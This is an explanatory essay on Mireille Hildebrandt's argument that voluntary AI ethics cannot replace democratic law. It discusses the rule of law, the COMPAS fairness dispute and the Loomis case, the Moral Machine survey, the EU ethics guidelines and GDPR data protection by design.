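# Mireille Hildebrandt on why AI ethics cannot replace democratic law

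## Hildebrandt and the terms of her argument

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who studies how computer systems affect law. She argues that ethical principles that companies and developers adopt voluntarily cannot replace law that a legislature has enacted, that people can challenge in court and that the state can enforce. The dispute is about who should decide, for example, how a lender may score applicants with an algorithm or what an advertiser may record about the people it targets. Hildebrandt makes the case most fully in "Closure: On Ethics, Code, and Law", the closing chapter of *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020).

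Hildebrandt has held posts in both a law faculty and a science faculty. She is research professor on "Interfacing Law and Technology" at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where she co-directed the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society from 2019 to 2024. At Radboud University in Nijmegen, she held the chair in "Smart Environments, Data Protection and the Rule of Law" in the computing institute. She retired from that post on 1 July 2024 and is now professor emerita there. The European Research Council funded her project "Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law" (COHUBICOL) from 2019 to 2024. Computational law, in this sense, includes software that predicts court judgments from past texts and code that carries out legal obligations automatically, for instance on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

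The book grew out of Hildebrandt's post in Nijmegen. Radboud University's *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024* records that she taught a master's course called "Law in Cyberspace" from 2011 to 2019. She drafted the chapters while teaching it in the autumn of 2018. Oxford University Press suggested putting the draft online for anyone to comment on, and it went up in June 2019. One useful comment came from a student, who spotted an "and" that should have been an "or"; the error had made two alternative legal conditions both required. The finished book appeared in April 2020, free to read. Its reading guide describes the chapter on ethics as a "bonus" that can be read alongside chapter 2, on law and democracy. The chapter's origin explains some of its style. Hildebrandt is addressing engineers who have often met the social effects of their work under the heading of ethics, so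 she uses few footnotes and briefly states positions that she would defend at length in a monograph.

### Positive law and the rule of law

Positive law is law that a legislature enacts, independent courts interpret and the state can enforce. Drivers may disagree about how fast a considerate person would drive down a street, for example, but the legislature sets a speed limit, a court decides any dispute about whether it applied, and the state can collect fines from drivers who break it. COHUBICOL's *Positive Law* adds that such law is always the law of a particular jurisdiction. The speed limit does not apply to roads across the border.

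Hildebrandt follows the legal philosopher Herbert Hart in rejecting the view that law consists of orders backed by threats. Her standard counter-example is marriage. Nobody orders a couple to marry or threatens them if they don't. The rules define what counts as a marriage, and when a civil servant declares two people married, the declaration makes them so. This has consequences whether or not the couple had them in mind. Until 2018, for example, Dutch spouses who signed no prenuptial agreement shared their property, so a creditor of one could go after the assets of the other. Hildebrandt calls this "legal effect" and uses it to distinguish legal norms from moral ones, which have no comparable effect built into them. A legal norm takes effect whatever the moral inclinations of the person it addresses.

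Positive law alone guarantees little, since even a dictator can enact rules, publish them and enforce them efficiently. The rule of law also requires checks and balances that bind everyone, including governments, to law that people can contest in court. For example, a homeowner who is refused a building permit can take the municipality to court, and the municipality must obey the judgment. Hildebrandt's 2021 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM, *Understanding Law and the Rule of Law*, contrasts this with rule *by* law, in which those in power use law as an instrument of control and have the last word on what it means. Under the rule of law, she writes, people can "send them home" at elections and dispute their reading of the rules in court.

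Legislatures are subject to the same check. In 2006 the European Union adopted a directive that made telecom companies keep records of who their customers contacted, when and from where, though not what they said, for possible use by the police. The EU's Court of Justice struck the directive down in 2014. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary, because it covered everyone without distinction and set no objective limits on the use of the records.

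Hildebrandt traces this arrangement partly to the printing press. Kings once imposed written rules through judges who spoke in the king's name. As printing multiplied legal texts, applying them took study and experience, and the courts that had both came to stand between the ruler and the ruled. She also credits political struggle. Historians might dispute how much the press explains, but her argument about ethics depends only on the claim that independent courts are an achievement of particular societies, which a change in how those societies communicate and decide could undo.

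### Choice architecture and closure

A choice architecture is the way a law, an institution or a computer system arranges the options it presents to people. The phrase comes from nudge theory, which holds that people make predictable mistakes and that a designer can steer them by arranging their options. Cookie banners are an everyday example. A visitor who can accept tracking with one click but must open three menus to refuse it will probably accept.

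Hildebrandt (2022), in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, thinks nudge theory is "built on sand" but applies its vocabulary to legislation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also arranges options, in this case for the company asking for consent. The company must name the purpose for which it wants the data and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. The one large difference, in her view, is that a nudge works best on people who don't notice it, whereas a company can read, dispute and even disobey a statute's written demands.

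Closure is her least familiar term and the one her argument depends on most. It means settling a question about how people must act, so that they can rely on the answer. For example, driving on the left is morally no better than driving on the right, but all drivers need to share the same answer, and nobody can reopen the matter at a junction. Closure can still be revised, as when Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967. Under the rule of law, what matters is how a society reaches the answer. People must have had the chance to contest it, and a legislature, a public administration and independent courts share the work of settling it.

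Chapter 2 of the book gives an example of closure on a harder question. American police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS after their warrant expired, and in 2012 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, in force since 1791, covered a device that its drafters could not have imagined. The justices agreed unanimously that it did, so the evidence was excluded and police forces had a rule to follow. But they gave different reasons. Justice Scalia's opinion for the Court relied on the physical intrusion on the car, while Justice Sotomayor's concurrence relied on how much a record of someone's movements reveals. The difference did not affect the defendant, but it left lawyers unsure how the next dispute would be decided, and the Court went on to rule on searches of mobile phones in 2014 and on phone-location records in 2018. Hildebrandt's central claim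 is that law supplies this kind of closure and that ethics neither can nor should.

### Radbruch's three goals

Closure could be quick and clear but still monstrous, so Hildebrandt draws on Gustav Radbruch, a German legal philosopher who served as minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, to explain what else law must do. Radbruch held that law has three goals: legal certainty, justice and instrumentality.

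Legal certainty means that people can foresee what the law requires and can contest its meaning. Hildebrandt would not count a perfectly predictable rule as legally certain if no one could question its meaning. Justice means treating equal cases equally and unequal cases unequally, to the extent that they differ. It covers how benefits and burdens are distributed and whether punishment or compensation is proportionate to the wrong. Instrumentality means that law serves purposes set outside it, chiefly by a democratic legislature, though private people also use law for their own ends when they sign a contract or sue.

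These goals can conflict. In an invented case, a town sets a limit of 30 kilometres an hour outside a school after two accidents. At three in the morning, a camera catches a man doing 50 with his wife in labour beside him. Legal certainty supports fining him, because the sign was plain and other drivers have paid fines for the same speed. Justice supports leniency, because his case differs from that of a commuter who overslept. The town's purpose could support either result, since no child was on the road but a limit with exceptions may deter less. Suppose the town then discovers that drivers slow down most when it changes the limit every day without telling them. This policy might save more children than any sign, but nobody would be able to know what the law was.

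Radbruch offered no formula for such cases, and Hildebrandt thinks that is his strength. He refused to let any one goal always override the other two. A court has to find a balance in the case before it and give reasons that take all three seriously. She links this to Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or do not, and principles, which carry more or less weight depending on what is at stake. In the book she describes what happens to law when one goal always takes priority. *The Artificial Intelligence of European Union Law*, her short 2020 article for the German Law Journal, instead asks what happens when one goal is missing.

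| Goal | If it always overrides the others | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty | Law becomes mechanical administration, cut off from morality and politics | People depend on the ethical inclinations of those in power, or on arbitrary rule by law |
| Justice | Law becomes a moralistic enterprise | Law becomes rigid legalism, or rule by whoever holds power |
| Instrumentality | Law becomes arbitrary rule by law | Law becomes morality, and policy-makers look for other tools, such as regulation through technology |

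The top right entry bears most directly on AI ethics. Without legal certainty, on this account, a person's protection depends on whether the powerful happen to be decent. Ethics still matters, because a decent ruler is better than a cruel one, but the subjects of either cannot rely on the law if the ruler's mood changes.

Nazi rule made it harder to defend the refusal to rank the goals of law. In a brief text of 1945, Radbruch attacked the maxims that "a law is a law" and that law is whatever benefits the people, and concluded that enactments not even meant to achieve justice are not law. Hildebrandt reads this as a threshold rather than a ranking with justice on top. On her reading, a statute meant to be just is still law if it fails, and courts must weigh its defects against the other goals, while a statute never meant to be just is not law. The reading is coherent, but someone must decide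 which statutes were never meant to be just. That judgment is partly moral, and Hildebrandt never meant her separation of law from ethics to be complete.

### What she means by "ethics"

The closing chapter distinguishes two meanings of "doing ethics". One is moral philosophy, the study of how to justify actions, and the other is acting well. A programmer who refuses to build a feature that tricks elderly customers acts ethically even if she has never read any philosophy. Hildebrandt uses the word "ethics" for both and treats "ethical" and "moral" as synonyms.

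Hildebrandt thinks the study of ethics matters once people reason about technology in general. Her example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked visitors which lives a self-driving car should spare. In her view, although the experiment looks like a neutral opinion poll, its questions assume a version of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most benefit, so even visitors who had never heard of the theory gave answers that relied on its assumptions.

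Neither sense quite fits a company's published AI principles, which are not philosophy and are at most a promise of good conduct. The chapter still covers such documents, because Hildebrandt warns that ethics may end up in the hands of developers or "behind the closed doors of the board room". But an objection to boardrooms deciding ethical questions does not by itself count against moral philosophy, so the two need separate assessment.

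Lists of this kind were common when she wrote. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI to discuss good practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, followed in January 2017 with 23 principles drawn up at a conference in Asilomar, California. Google published its own principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project. In spring 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, then issued its own principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed the field in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and found 84 such documents, the great majority published after 2016. Transparency, fairness,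 avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half, but no single principle appeared in all 84.

Ben Wagner had already voiced suspicion of the trend in his 2018 essay "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation", which appeared in a volume Hildebrandt co-edited. The closing chapter includes the essay in its reading list.

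## Why she says ethics cannot do the work of law

Hildebrandt shares some of Wagner's suspicion that companies take up ethics to escape regulation, but her main argument would hold even if every company meant what it published about ethics. For example, engineers who sincerely want a lender's credit-scoring software to be fair still have to decide what fairness requires. Some applicants will disagree with them, and nobody has authorised the engineers to decide for everyone else.

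The argument is spread over the closing chapter. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. People disagree about ethics. They have no agreed way of ending the disagreement, and they don't even agree that a universal consensus is worth seeking.
2. A constitutional democracy may not impose one ethical view on everybody, whether the view belongs to the majority or to a minority.
3. People still have to coordinate what they do. For that they need settled rules, which even those who dislike the rules can rely on.
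4. Law supplies such rules through legislatures, courts and enforcement.
5. Ethics cannot supply this closure, because nobody has the authority to end an ethical argument. It also should not, because ending the argument would mean imposing one side's view.
6. Computer code can supply closure too. A developer who builds an ethical choice into a system settles the question for the people subject to it, without a vote and with no guarantee that they can challenge the result in court.

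Hildebrandt argues that a moral argument, unlike a law, does not bind the people who reject it. Moral arguments still change what people do, and ethics covers many matters that the law ignores. Her case therefore depends mostly on its second step, the claim that a democracy may not impose an ethical view.

### Why code is the competitor

Engineers' ethical opinions can bind other people once they are built into software. If a lender's engineers decide that it is fair to score people by postcode, an applicant from a poor district may be turned down without ever learning why. The program settles the question for her about as firmly as a statute would. Hildebrandt calls this the force of technology, meaning the power of a system's design to make some actions possible and others impossible, whatever laws have been enacted.

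This explains two remarks in the chapter that seem to conflict. Hildebrandt writes that ethics is not a competitor of law, but later that the rule of law faces "a dangerous competitor" if ethics aligns with the force of technology. The engineers' view about postcodes was harmless to the rule of law while they were only arguing about it, but became a competitor once they had built it into the software.

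Hildebrandt argues that the problem remains even when the intentions are good. She imagines an algorithm that forces every advertising system to be fair in some exactly defined sense. She says this might be a wonderful way to achieve that one kind of fairness, but it would leave ethical choice mainly to the people who understand the code or decide where to use it. She has since taken a harder line on turning law itself into software, concluding in a 2023 position paper that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies.

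In Hildebrandt's view, code that competes with law is still subject to it. The refused applicant may have a claim under data protection or anti-discrimination law. Code competes with law most successfully where no statute covers the decision, or where people cannot find out enough about the decision to sue.

### Three supporting arguments

Hildebrandt's first reason for worrying about this rivalry is that people can disobey a law. The man who drove his wife to hospital at 50 kilometres an hour broke the limit and could then ask a court for leniency. Had his car been unable to exceed 30, he could not have chosen to break the limit, and there would have been no case for a court to hear. In her German Law Journal article, Hildebrandt points out that breaking the criminal law makes the offender punishable but does not itself result in punishment, because the state may use force only if further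 conditions are met. With software, the consequence often follows the breach automatically.

Disobedience can also change the law. In 1955 Claudette Colvin, a black teenager, refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. She became a plaintiff in the case that ended segregation on the city's buses. A system that physically kept her out of the seat would have made her protest impossible.

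The contrast between law and code is one of degree, since people often find ways around software, and a prison cell leaves little room for disobedience. Hildebrandt says only that code *may* leave none. In her example, an advertising algorithm shows well-paid jobs to white men because that brings in more revenue. A website owner who objects may find this very hard to stop, but could presumably drop the advertising service and lose the income.

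Her second argument is that competition can penalise ethical firms. Suppose two online shops sell the same phone. One lets visitors refuse tracking, while the other shuts out anyone who refuses, earns more from advertisers and charges ten euros less. The first may go out of business. Hildebrandt reads EU data protection law as forbidding the second shop's practice, and if the law binds both shops, the first can let visitors refuse tracking without being undercut in this way. On this argument, law makes ethical conduct easier. This works only if the regulator enforces the law against the competitor, because a rule that only scrupulous firms obey leaves them worse off than before.

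In her third argument, from the same article, Hildebrandt warns about what happens when legal certainty disappears. A lender that promises to ignore postcodes can drop the promise when its board changes, and applicants may then have nothing to cite in court. Customers can sometimes protect themselves by going elsewhere, but her main example comes from the criminal courts, where defendants cannot choose which software the court consults.

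### The COMPAS score

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it to help prison and probation authorities place and supervise offenders, and some courts began using it in sentencing. It gives scores from one to ten based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview.

In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts every score above four as "higher risk" and gives these results:

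| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. White defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe replied with figures like those in the bottom row, showing that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

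*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the data set contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting this barely changes the error rates in the first two rows, so the main finding stands.

Hildebrandt says that COMPAS was equally accurate for black and white defendants. She follows ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly for 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white ones. Those figures cover only defendants with higher-risk scores. When low scores are included, COMPAS was correct for about 64 percent of black defendants and 67 percent of white ones, based on ProPublica's numbers.

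### Why accuracy cannot settle the dispute

Both sides had their figures broadly right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an identity that holds for any score that sorts people into high and low risk:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the share of the group that reoffends.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
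- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates low risk.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score rates high risk.

Suppose there are two groups of 600 people, and half of group A reoffends while 40 percent of group B does. In both groups, the score misses 35 percent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.35), and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend (PPV = 0.6).

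Group A has 300 reoffenders, and the score flags 195 of them. If those 195 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, the total is 325, so 130 people are flagged wrongly, which is 43 percent of the 300 who do not reoffend. In group B, the score flags 260 people, including 156 of the 240 reoffenders. The other 104 are flagged wrongly, which is 29 percent of the 360 who do not reoffend. The score treats both groups alike by Northpointe's standard, since 60 percent of the people flagged in each group reoffend, but people who do not reoffend are more likely to be flagged in group A.

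Now suppose an engineer adjusts the score so that it wrongly flags 35 percent of non-reoffenders in each group and still misses 35 percent of reoffenders. Flags would then be correct for 65 percent of the people flagged in group A, but only 55 percent in group B. Members of group B could fairly complain that a flag is less reliable for them.

In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, an imperfect score cannot equalise all three measures. Keeping the PPV equal while lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level would miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group. In the United States that would raise a constitutional question, because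 the state would be treating defendants differently by race.

Even p is open to dispute. The data record arrests and charges, and many offenders are never caught. In 2015 American police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the difference in the groups' recorded reoffending partly reflects policing.

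This is why Hildebrandt says that we cannot use accuracy to decide which unfairness to accept. Northpointe was right that some disparity was unavoidable, but that did not make this particular disparity unavoidable. Someone had to choose between detaining more people who would not have reoffended and releasing more who would, and which group would bear more of the mistakes. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

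### Who should make the choice

Hildebrandt asks computer scientists to explain the trade-offs of each design choice and to look for designs that reduce the unfairness. She does not think anyone can demand that they settle the issue, because society has not agreed on which errors are worse.

Hildebrandt uses ethics as a source of arguments. A crude utilitarian might compare the total harm from wrongful detentions with the total harm from new crimes and choose the lesser. She objects that this ignores who is harmed, and that the damage may grow if the same communities are repeatedly treated with suspicion. She suggests trying a principle from the philosopher John Rawls, under which an inequality is acceptable only if it also benefits the worst off. For COMPAS, that might mean ruling out any design that adds to the burdens of already disadvantaged people.

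Ethical arguments can improve a decision without ending the dispute. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the view that fairness requires only that a score mean the same for every group. He points out that people do not apply that test to ordinary hiring.

Hildebrandt argues that the decision itself belongs to law, with legislatures making the political choice and courts applying it to individual cases. She would let judges use software to challenge their assessments but not to replace them, because judges who stop weighing the factors themselves may lose the ability to do so. She does not assume that judges are fairer than programs, and notes that refusing to use an algorithm can leave unfair treatment by people undetected.

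Her example of a court addressing the problem is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

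Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe kept the formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score was based on data about groups and took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal. It noted that Loomis could check the answers about his criminal history and dispute the resulting scores, and that the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. It also required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must carry warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about racial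 disparity.

In her account of the case, Hildebrandt mistakenly attributes remarks about Loomis's high risk to a court of appeals. The prosecution and the trial judge made those remarks. The court of appeals had referred the question to a higher court without deciding it.

The ruling gave Wisconsin's judges a rule that no company's ethical principles could have imposed on them. But legal closure can be incomplete, as it was here. Loomis could contest the answers that went into the score but not the weight the formula gave them. The court also did not choose between the competing kinds of fairness. Loomis had not brought a claim about race, and the court addressed the subject by requiring a warning.

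It is also uncertain how much the limits restrain judges. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicts that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Hildebrandt describes a classroom exercise from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in which students playing judges relied heavily on risk ratings, and hardly any asked how accurate the ratings were. The exercise was a teaching tool and not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a written warning may not do much to stop judges from relying on the ratings uncritically.

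### Doesn't law impose an ethical view too?

Anti-discrimination law seems to contradict the second step of the argument. Suppose a landlord sincerely believes that he should rent only to members of his own church. The law forbids this and can make him pay compensation. A majority has used a statute to impose its ethical view on someone who disagrees. If a democracy may do that, it is unclear why disagreement about ethics should count against settling other questions on ethical grounds.

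Hildebrandt argues that law embodies a "meta-ethics". It protects everyone's freedom to live by their own ethics, within the limits needed to give others the same freedom, without prescribing how people should live. A landlord, for example, may believe and worship as he likes, but he may not run his business in a way that makes it harder for people of other faiths to find a home. Hildebrandt accepts that this is itself a moral position, based on the idea that a government owes all its citizens equal concern and respect.

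The answer explains why a democracy may restrict the landlord at all, but not where the restriction should stop. Many legal systems make exceptions for someone letting a room in their own home, and a church can usually insist that its priests share its faith. In each case both sides can appeal to their freedom to live by their own ethics, so a legislature has to make an ordinary ethical choice about whose freedom matters more.

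Other laws do not fit the answer at all. A ban on cruelty to animals exists because most people think cruelty is wrong, and it binds those who disagree. It doesn't protect any person's freedom to live by their own ethics.

So the second step is too strong. Democracies regularly impose ethical views, and Hildebrandt herself says that legal norms sometimes impose particular ethical choices. She can defend the narrower claim that nobody may impose an ethical view on others unless they had a say in the decision and can still contest it. The landlord can vote, campaign for an exemption and argue in court that the statute does not cover him. When a lender's software rejects an applicant based on its engineers' idea of fairness, the applicant has no such ways to influence or challenge that idea unless the law provides them.

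The narrower claim is enough for her conclusion about code, but it makes the argument depend more on how real institutions behave. If law's advantage is that people have the chance to take part and object, a statute drafted by lobbyists has less of that advantage, as does a court that lets a company keep its formula secret.

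## Her criticism of voluntary ethics initiatives and her alternative

Hildebrandt's main objection to corporate AI ethics is that companies settle ethical questions in private and then enforce their answers through technology. For example, a lender's engineers may spend weeks debating whether to use postcodes, and the board may then overrule them, but a rejected applicant learns only that the loan was refused.

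Hildebrandt criticises voluntary ethics initiatives without accusing particular firms. In the closing chapter she writes of the boardrooms of "Big Tech", and she also includes the communities of developers who write open-source software or maintain blockchains. Anyone may inspect these developers' code, but that makes little difference to people who can't read it.

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the team member blamed the British government for that. She had some grounds for blaming someone else, since the data came from a London hospital trust that the British data protection regulator ruled in 2017 had broken the law. But DeepMind had accepted the records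 despite its confidence in its own ethics, and a regulator had to settle whether the trust should have handed them over.

### The Moral Machine

In each question of the Moral Machine survey, a self-driving car cannot stop in time and must either stay on course or swerve. Somebody dies either way. A visitor might have to choose between an elderly couple on the crossing and a child in the car. The researchers varied the number, age and sex of the people, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and several other features. They collected about 40 million decisions and compared them across countries. Hildebrandt mistakes the number of decisions for the number of visitors.

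Hildebrandt calls the utilitarianism behind the survey "naive" because it confuses two versions of the theory. Act-utilitarians judge each act by the benefit it produces, while rule-utilitarians look for the rule that would produce the most benefit if everybody followed it. Car software needs a rule, since the same program runs in thousands of cars. But the survey presents each accident in isolation, with hardly any context. A visitor who saves the child in the car has not considered whether old people would still dare to cross the road if every car did the same.

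She also doubts that the survey answers are settled preferences that researchers can add up, because people may answer differently depending on whether they imagine themselves in the car or in front of it. She would ask them to choose from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be the victim. She points out that this would move the survey away from utilitarianism, because people behind the veil must look for reasons that anyone could accept.

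Hildebrandt expects the researchers to reply that they only measured opinions and did not endorse a moral theory. She answers by drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that nobody can observe anything without a prior theory of what to look for. Before the researchers could count preferences for saving the young, they had to decide that age was a feature worth varying and that a click on a picture expressed a moral preference.

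This is a good answer to the claim of neutrality, but it doesn't show that the survey is utilitarian. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill by intervening could choose never to swerve, and someone else could always spare the pedestrians who were crossing legally. Neither would be maximising benefit. The clearer fault is that visitors could not answer that a car should ignore people's age.

The German parliament gave roughly that answer in its 2021 law on autonomous driving. If an accident endangers human lives whatever the car does, the software may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. Visitors to the Moral Machine had generally preferred to save the young, but unlike the survey results, the law binds manufacturers.

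### The European guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society, and one of their tasks was to write ethics guidelines based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Wagner criticized this plan before the group had published anything. He asked why the Commission did not simply call for the implementation of fundamental rights if it wanted companies to respect them. He feared that the guidelines would turn those rights into "potential fundamental rights", which nobody could claim in court and which the Commission would make binding only after enough public violations. He asked sardonically whether companies that wanted proper rules should break the guidelines as often as possible. However, the guidelines could not repeal any existing right, so his worry makes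 most sense for harms that no statute yet covered.

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018. Three weeks later, in slides for a talk titled *The Ethics of Law and the Laws of Ethics*, Hildebrandt (2019) singled out two passages and quoted them without comment. One claimed that "on the whole, AI's benefits outweigh its risks", and the other announced a mechanism through which companies and other organisations could "voluntarily endorse" the guidelines. On another slide, her only comment is "OOPS", in response to the group's statement that human dignity means treating people as individuals and not "merely as data subjects". "Data subjects" is the GDPR's term for the people whom data describe.

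AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) uses the claim about benefits as a premise. The executive summary lists healthcare, education and climate change as areas where AI can help, and concludes that Europe should maximise the benefits and minimise the risks, without comparing any particular benefit with any particular harm. The draft does not offer voluntary endorsement as an alternative to law, since the passage on endorsement is immediately followed by an assurance that the group did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

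Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work, describes the reaction to its draft in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. More than 500 people and organisations commented, and many objected that the draft confused ethics with law and at worst suggested ethics washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible while avoiding binding rules. The group assigned a small "legal task force" to remove this risk from the text.

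The draft had treated respect for fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles as a single component of trustworthy AI. The final version of 8 April 2019 separates law from ethics. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. A lender could therefore no longer present obeying anti-discrimination law as one of its ethical commitments. The group also added a section on conflicts between principles, under which developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. But the guidelines remained voluntary and gave nobody a new right to go to court.

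Smuha thinks critics who complained about this chose the wrong target. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. In June 2019 the same group recommended that the EU consider binding rules for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives, including mandatory audits and advance checks. When the Commission later proposed legal obligations for high-risk AI, it based them on the guidelines' seven requirements, such as human oversight and transparency. It is therefore hard to believe that the guidelines served mainly to prevent legislation, even if some members may have hoped they would.

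One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was unhappy for other reasons. In an article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought them the best in the world on the subject. He dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy and a dishonest company with reliable AI will just behave badly more effectively. He saw the ethics debate as decoration for a large investment strategy and hoped the next Commission would draw "red lines" for AI.

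Smuha points out that the final text applies "trustworthy" to the people and organisations around a system as well as the system itself. She also records that any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed instead.

Metzinger also called the guidelines vague and short-sighted, faults that better drafting could have fixed. Hildebrandt's argument would apply even to clear and demanding guidelines, as long as organisations could choose whether to follow them.

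### What may be left to ethics

Wagner does not want to abolish ethical frameworks. He proposes six minimum conditions for taking one seriously:

1. The organisation involves everyone with a stake in the technology, early and regularly.
2. It provides for independent oversight from outside.
3. It makes clear how it reaches its decisions and why.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those and not others.
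5. It does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

A lender that met all six would deserve more trust than one that only published principles on its website. But a refused applicant who persuaded the outside overseers might still be unable to make the lender obey them.

In a 2018 article on constitutional democracy and AI, Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission, drew the boundary by subject, arguing that any matter that concerns fundamental rights or is important to the state needs a law passed by a parliament. On this test, a bank could decide how its chatbot greets customers, but not what counts as discrimination in lending. Many cases will be harder to classify, since almost any use of personal data involves the right to privacy in some way.

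### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt's alternative, which she calls "legal protection by design", also relies on software design. It means building legal rights and ways to contest decisions into a system, as the law requires. She contrasts it with "legal by design", the attempt to translate legal norms into code so that users cannot break them.

Her example of legal by design is a contract that obliges a lorry driver to deliver a load within a reasonable time. For software to enforce the contract automatically, someone must decide in advance what "reasonable" means, for instance six hours. A court could take a flooded road into account afterwards, but the program can do so only if its programmers anticipated floods.

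The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes the other approach. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires organisations to build safeguards into their systems without specifying which ones. By default, a system may process only the data necessary for each purpose, and it may not make data available to an unlimited audience unless the person concerned takes some action. A running app may therefore let users share their routes, but it should not publish routes that start at users' front doors unless they opt out. What an organisation must do depends on cost and on what is technically possible, and it increases with the risk, so a hospital has to do more than a running club.

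Engineers had recommended privacy by design for years, but companies were free to ignore it until May 2018, when the GDPR made it a legal duty. Hildebrandt argues that this duty goes beyond privacy, because Article 25 refers to risks to people's "rights and freedoms" in general. On her reading, if a lender's use of postcodes leads to unlawful discrimination by ethnic origin, the lender must redesign the software. Whether to redesign it is an ethical decision if the software only disadvantages people from poor districts and no law forbids that.

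The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. When a lender relies on the exception for contracts or for consent, it must let the applicant request human intervention, put her case and contest the result. The lender has to plan for this when it designs the system, because a human reviewer can check little without a record of why the software refused the applicant.

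### Does it share the fault she finds in code?

Safeguards in software also restrict what people can do, and a legally required setting may be just as hard to disobey as any other. Hildebrandt therefore sets two conditions. The public must help decide the scope of the protection, through the legislature and, for example, public assessments of a technology. People subject to the protection must also be able to contest its application in court.

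Credit scoring shows how a court challenge can work. In 2020 Hildebrandt listed as an open question whether the GDPR's limits on automated decisions still apply if software prepares the decision and a person rubber-stamps it. An applicant refused by a German lender took a related dispute to court. The credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and the lender made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

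Public participation is harder to find. The EU's legislature enacted Article 25, but engineers choose the measures, and their choice can involve a view of what privacy is. For example, one method makes each person in a data set indistinguishable from several others, while another adds random noise to the results so nobody can learn much about whether a particular person is in the data. The people concerned rarely have a say in which method a company uses. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, notes that EU regulators recommend consulting them, but the GDPR requires this only "where appropriate".

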